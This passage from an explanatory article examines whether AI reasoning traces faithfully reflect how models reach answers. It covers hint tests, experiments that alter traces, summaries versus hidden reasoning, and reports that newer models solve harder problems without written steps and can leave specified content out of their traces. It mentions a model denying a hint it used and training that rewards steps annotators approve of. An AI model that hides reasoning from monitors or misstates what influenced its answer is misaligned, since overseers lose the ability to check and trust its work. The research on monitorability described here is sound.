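Mehta also told models to look for hints and state what they found. The models then appeared to mention the hint in every trial that had one, but they also appeared to report one in 68.2% of trials that had none. Both figures may be too high, because a program counted any response that contained certain words, including "hint", so "I see no hints" would count as mentioning one. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and raised the rate at which models followed the misleading hints by 23.7 points.

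Mehta reports that in 2025 Chen and others, a different team from the one behind ReasonDiag, extended hint tests to dedicated reasoning models. In some cases a model denied noticing a hint it had demonstrably used. Such a denial is better evidence of an unfaithful trace than silence, because it is a false statement about the process, not just an omission.

It is debatable how much we can conclude when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues in its subtitle that a chain of thought can be faithful "without hint verbalization", that is, without mentioning the hint. No explanation lists every influence, and a trace can accurately describe some causes of an answer while leaving out others. In the Hubble question, the user's suggestion might lead the model to recall 1992, and the model might then really subtract it from 2025. The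 trace would describe the subtraction correctly but omit the influence of the user's suggestion.

A reader may still catch an error when the model's visible steps don't mention the hint that influenced its answer. Mehta gives the hypothetical example of a model that is asked for 15 plus 27, is given a tag with the answer 40, and writes "15 + 27 = 40" without mentioning the tag. A reader who has never seen the tag can still work out that the sum is 42.

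Users can run a simple hint test by asking the question again in a new conversation without giving their own opinion. Models can give different answers to the same question by chance, so showing that the opinion mattered takes several tries. If the answer changes from 33 to 35 every time the user leaves out the opinion, the opinion probably caused the error, whatever reason appears in the trace.

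### Altering the steps

Experimenters can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with a language model from Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and then asked for its answer.

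In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the experimenters changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model carried on to 6%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%, an answer that clearly depended on the altered step.

Lanham and colleagues summarise each test with the area over a curve. If *s*(*f*) is the share of answers that stay the same when the model has only the first fraction *f* of its trace, then

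$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 s(f)\,df$$

This is roughly the average share of answers that change, taken over all the places where the experimenters could cut the trace. A score of 0 means that the model always gives the same answer, even without a trace. The test with added mistakes uses the same measure, with *f* as the position of the mistake. These are the results for five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AOC, trace cut short | AOC, mistake added |
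|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied most on its trace for algebra, where it did badly without one. For the easiest science questions, the trace almost never changed the answer, so those traces were probably post-hoc explanations. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the model's answers but barely improved its accuracy, which shows that a model can rely on a trace even when it helps little.

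More capable models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) more often than those of a model with 175 billion. In a separate test on addition, larger models relied less on written steps, and models of every size relied on them less for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller model when a faithful explanation is important, but that could be a poor choice for someone who mainly wants a correct answer.

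An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the altered step, because the model may have detected the error and worked around it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, annotators found cases where a model bypassed an inserted error without mentioning it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reduces this problem by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it, so the model can't write a correction. It also examines the model's internal state to distinguish a real breakdown in reasoning from a superficial change in the output. However, it uses only traces with correct final answers, as is standard in such tests, so its results don't directly describe wrong answers, which matter most to someone looking for errors.

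A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either. If someone edits 1992 to 1990 in the Hubble trace, the model will probably answer 35. That would show that the model uses the date, but not that it chose 1992 to match the user's guess. This trace could therefore pass a test that alters steps but fail one that plants a hint.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that they had no separate way to observe the model's real reasoning. Each test can rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, but a trace that passes all of them may still be unfaithful.

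Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) that corrupting a reasoning step changed models' answers much more often when the models had split the question into smaller questions. Splitting the question doesn't necessarily make errors easier for people to find. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, readers located errors in decomposed traces somewhat less often than in plain steps, although that difference could be due to chance.

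### Correct answers with meaningless traces

A trace might help a model even if its content doesn't matter. Palod and colleagues cite experiments showing that models can produce correct answers with traces that are meaningless or make no sense to a user. Training can also make traces harder to understand. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get mathematics problems right, its text became largely unintelligible.

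Lanham and colleagues tested two ways a reasoning trace could improve a model's accuracy other than through its meaning. They replaced the trace with rows of dots to see whether the model simply benefited from more computation, and accuracy didn't improve. They also had another model paraphrase the trace to see whether the first model was hiding information in its choice of words, and accuracy stayed almost the same. The model therefore seemed to benefit from the meaning of the text.

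Newer results are less clear. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could be helped to answer factual questions both by filler text and by facts from its own reasoning trace.

A single system is enough to show that a correct answer doesn't require a meaningful trace, but these results don't support a general conclusion that the traces of large models are meaningless. Showing that a particular commercial model ignores the meaning of its trace would require altering that model's traces and finding that its answers hardly changed. The algebra results suggest the opposite, at least for the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023, whose trace changed its answer more than 60% of the time.

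### Full traces, summaries and hidden reasoning

Researchers can alter a trace only if they have it and can make the model continue from the altered version. Users of most commercial products can't do either. This table compares what a checker can establish in each case, assuming that they have the question, the answer and access to outside sources:

| Check | Full trace | Summary | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
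| Is the answer true? | Yes, with outside evidence | Yes, with outside evidence | Yes, with outside evidence |
| Are the premises true? | Yes, for every premise stated | Only those the summary includes | Only those the answer includes |
| Does each step follow? | Yes, if the premises are there | Only if the summary gives both premises and conclusion | Only for steps in the answer |
| Does the answer match the working? | Yes | Only for the parts disclosed | Unknown |
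| Did the steps determine the answer? | Only by altering them | Unknown | Unknown |

Yu and colleagues stress that checking whether a trace agrees with the answer can't settle the last question. The Hubble trace that ends in 33 is consistent with its answer, but it would be just as consistent if the model had started from 33.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of what a full reasoning trace should give a human checker. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. The paper keeps both separate from faithfulness. For example, if a model guessed a theorem and then wrote a clear, complete proof, the proof would be easy to check but would misrepresent how the model found the result.

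A summary of a reasoning trace may misreport how the model reached its answer because the trace doesn't reflect the model's process or because the summary doesn't reflect the trace. If 40% of traces mentioned the influence that decided the answer, and summaries kept half of those mentions, only 20% of summaries would mention it. When a summary doesn't mention the user's guess, the reader can't tell whether it was also missing from the trace.

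Summaries are more useful as arguments for an answer than as records of how the model reached it, because a reader can check any facts and arithmetic they include. Yu and colleagues note that a summary can help people check an answer, especially when they haven't seen the original question.

When a product shows no reasoning, the user can ask the model to justify its answer and list its sources. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, so it is poor evidence of how the model reached the answer, but it may contain premises and inferences that the user can check. The experiments on explanations showed that a one-sided justification can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Asking for checkable claims, such as the launch date and a source for it, is safer than asking for reasons to believe the answer.

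### Hard problems without visible reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models can now do much more without writing anything down. AISI studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The definition covers ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

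AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. Earlier models could only solve problems estimated to take such students about six minutes.

The reader experiments in earlier sections mostly used much easier problems, such as school mathematics that people could check in about a minute. A model like Astra probably doesn't need written steps for those, which makes it harder to assume that a tidy solution records how the model solved the problem. The model may still use the steps when it writes them, and its success at mathematics doesn't show that it could answer a legal question without written steps.

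AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models told to omit content, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Still, when a trace doesn't mention a fact, a reader has less reason to conclude that the model overlooked it.

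*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reported declines for their own latest models.

OpenAI researchers looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a written trace, and how well it can control what the trace contains. One cause of better unwritten reasoning was lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before later training teaches it to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or word fragments *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it is

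$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words. Developers try to reduce perplexity because models that predict text better are generally more capable. If Wang and colleagues are right, lower perplexity also lets a model do more of its reasoning outside the visible steps. Certain changes in architecture also had this effect, whereas reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the trace.

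In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong user draganover collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at unwritten reasoning. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal state through the same layers several times and so could do more work before it writes each word. The correlation alone can't show whether better prediction or some other difference between models accounts for the better unwritten reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

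More written reasoning still seems to help. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that monitorability improved as models wrote longer reasoning traces. But longer traces also take more work for a person to check.

Training can weaken the link between a trace and the model's process in other ways. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding answers for looking good may also affect the trace, because some of the same parts of the model often produce both. Rewarding individual steps, which developers can do with labels like those in PRM800K, is a more direct risk because the model may learn to write steps that annotators approve of rather than steps that reflect its reasoning. The paper also acknowledges that supervising steps could help people judge tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

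In mathematics, a checker can avoid much of this problem by asking for a complete solution. Even if Astra solves a problem without writing anything, it may be able to write out a proof afterward, and a mathematician can check that proof regardless of how the model found the answer. Asking for more text is much less useful for finding out which source a model relied on or whether it guessed, because the reply would be another post-hoc explanation, with no proof to check.
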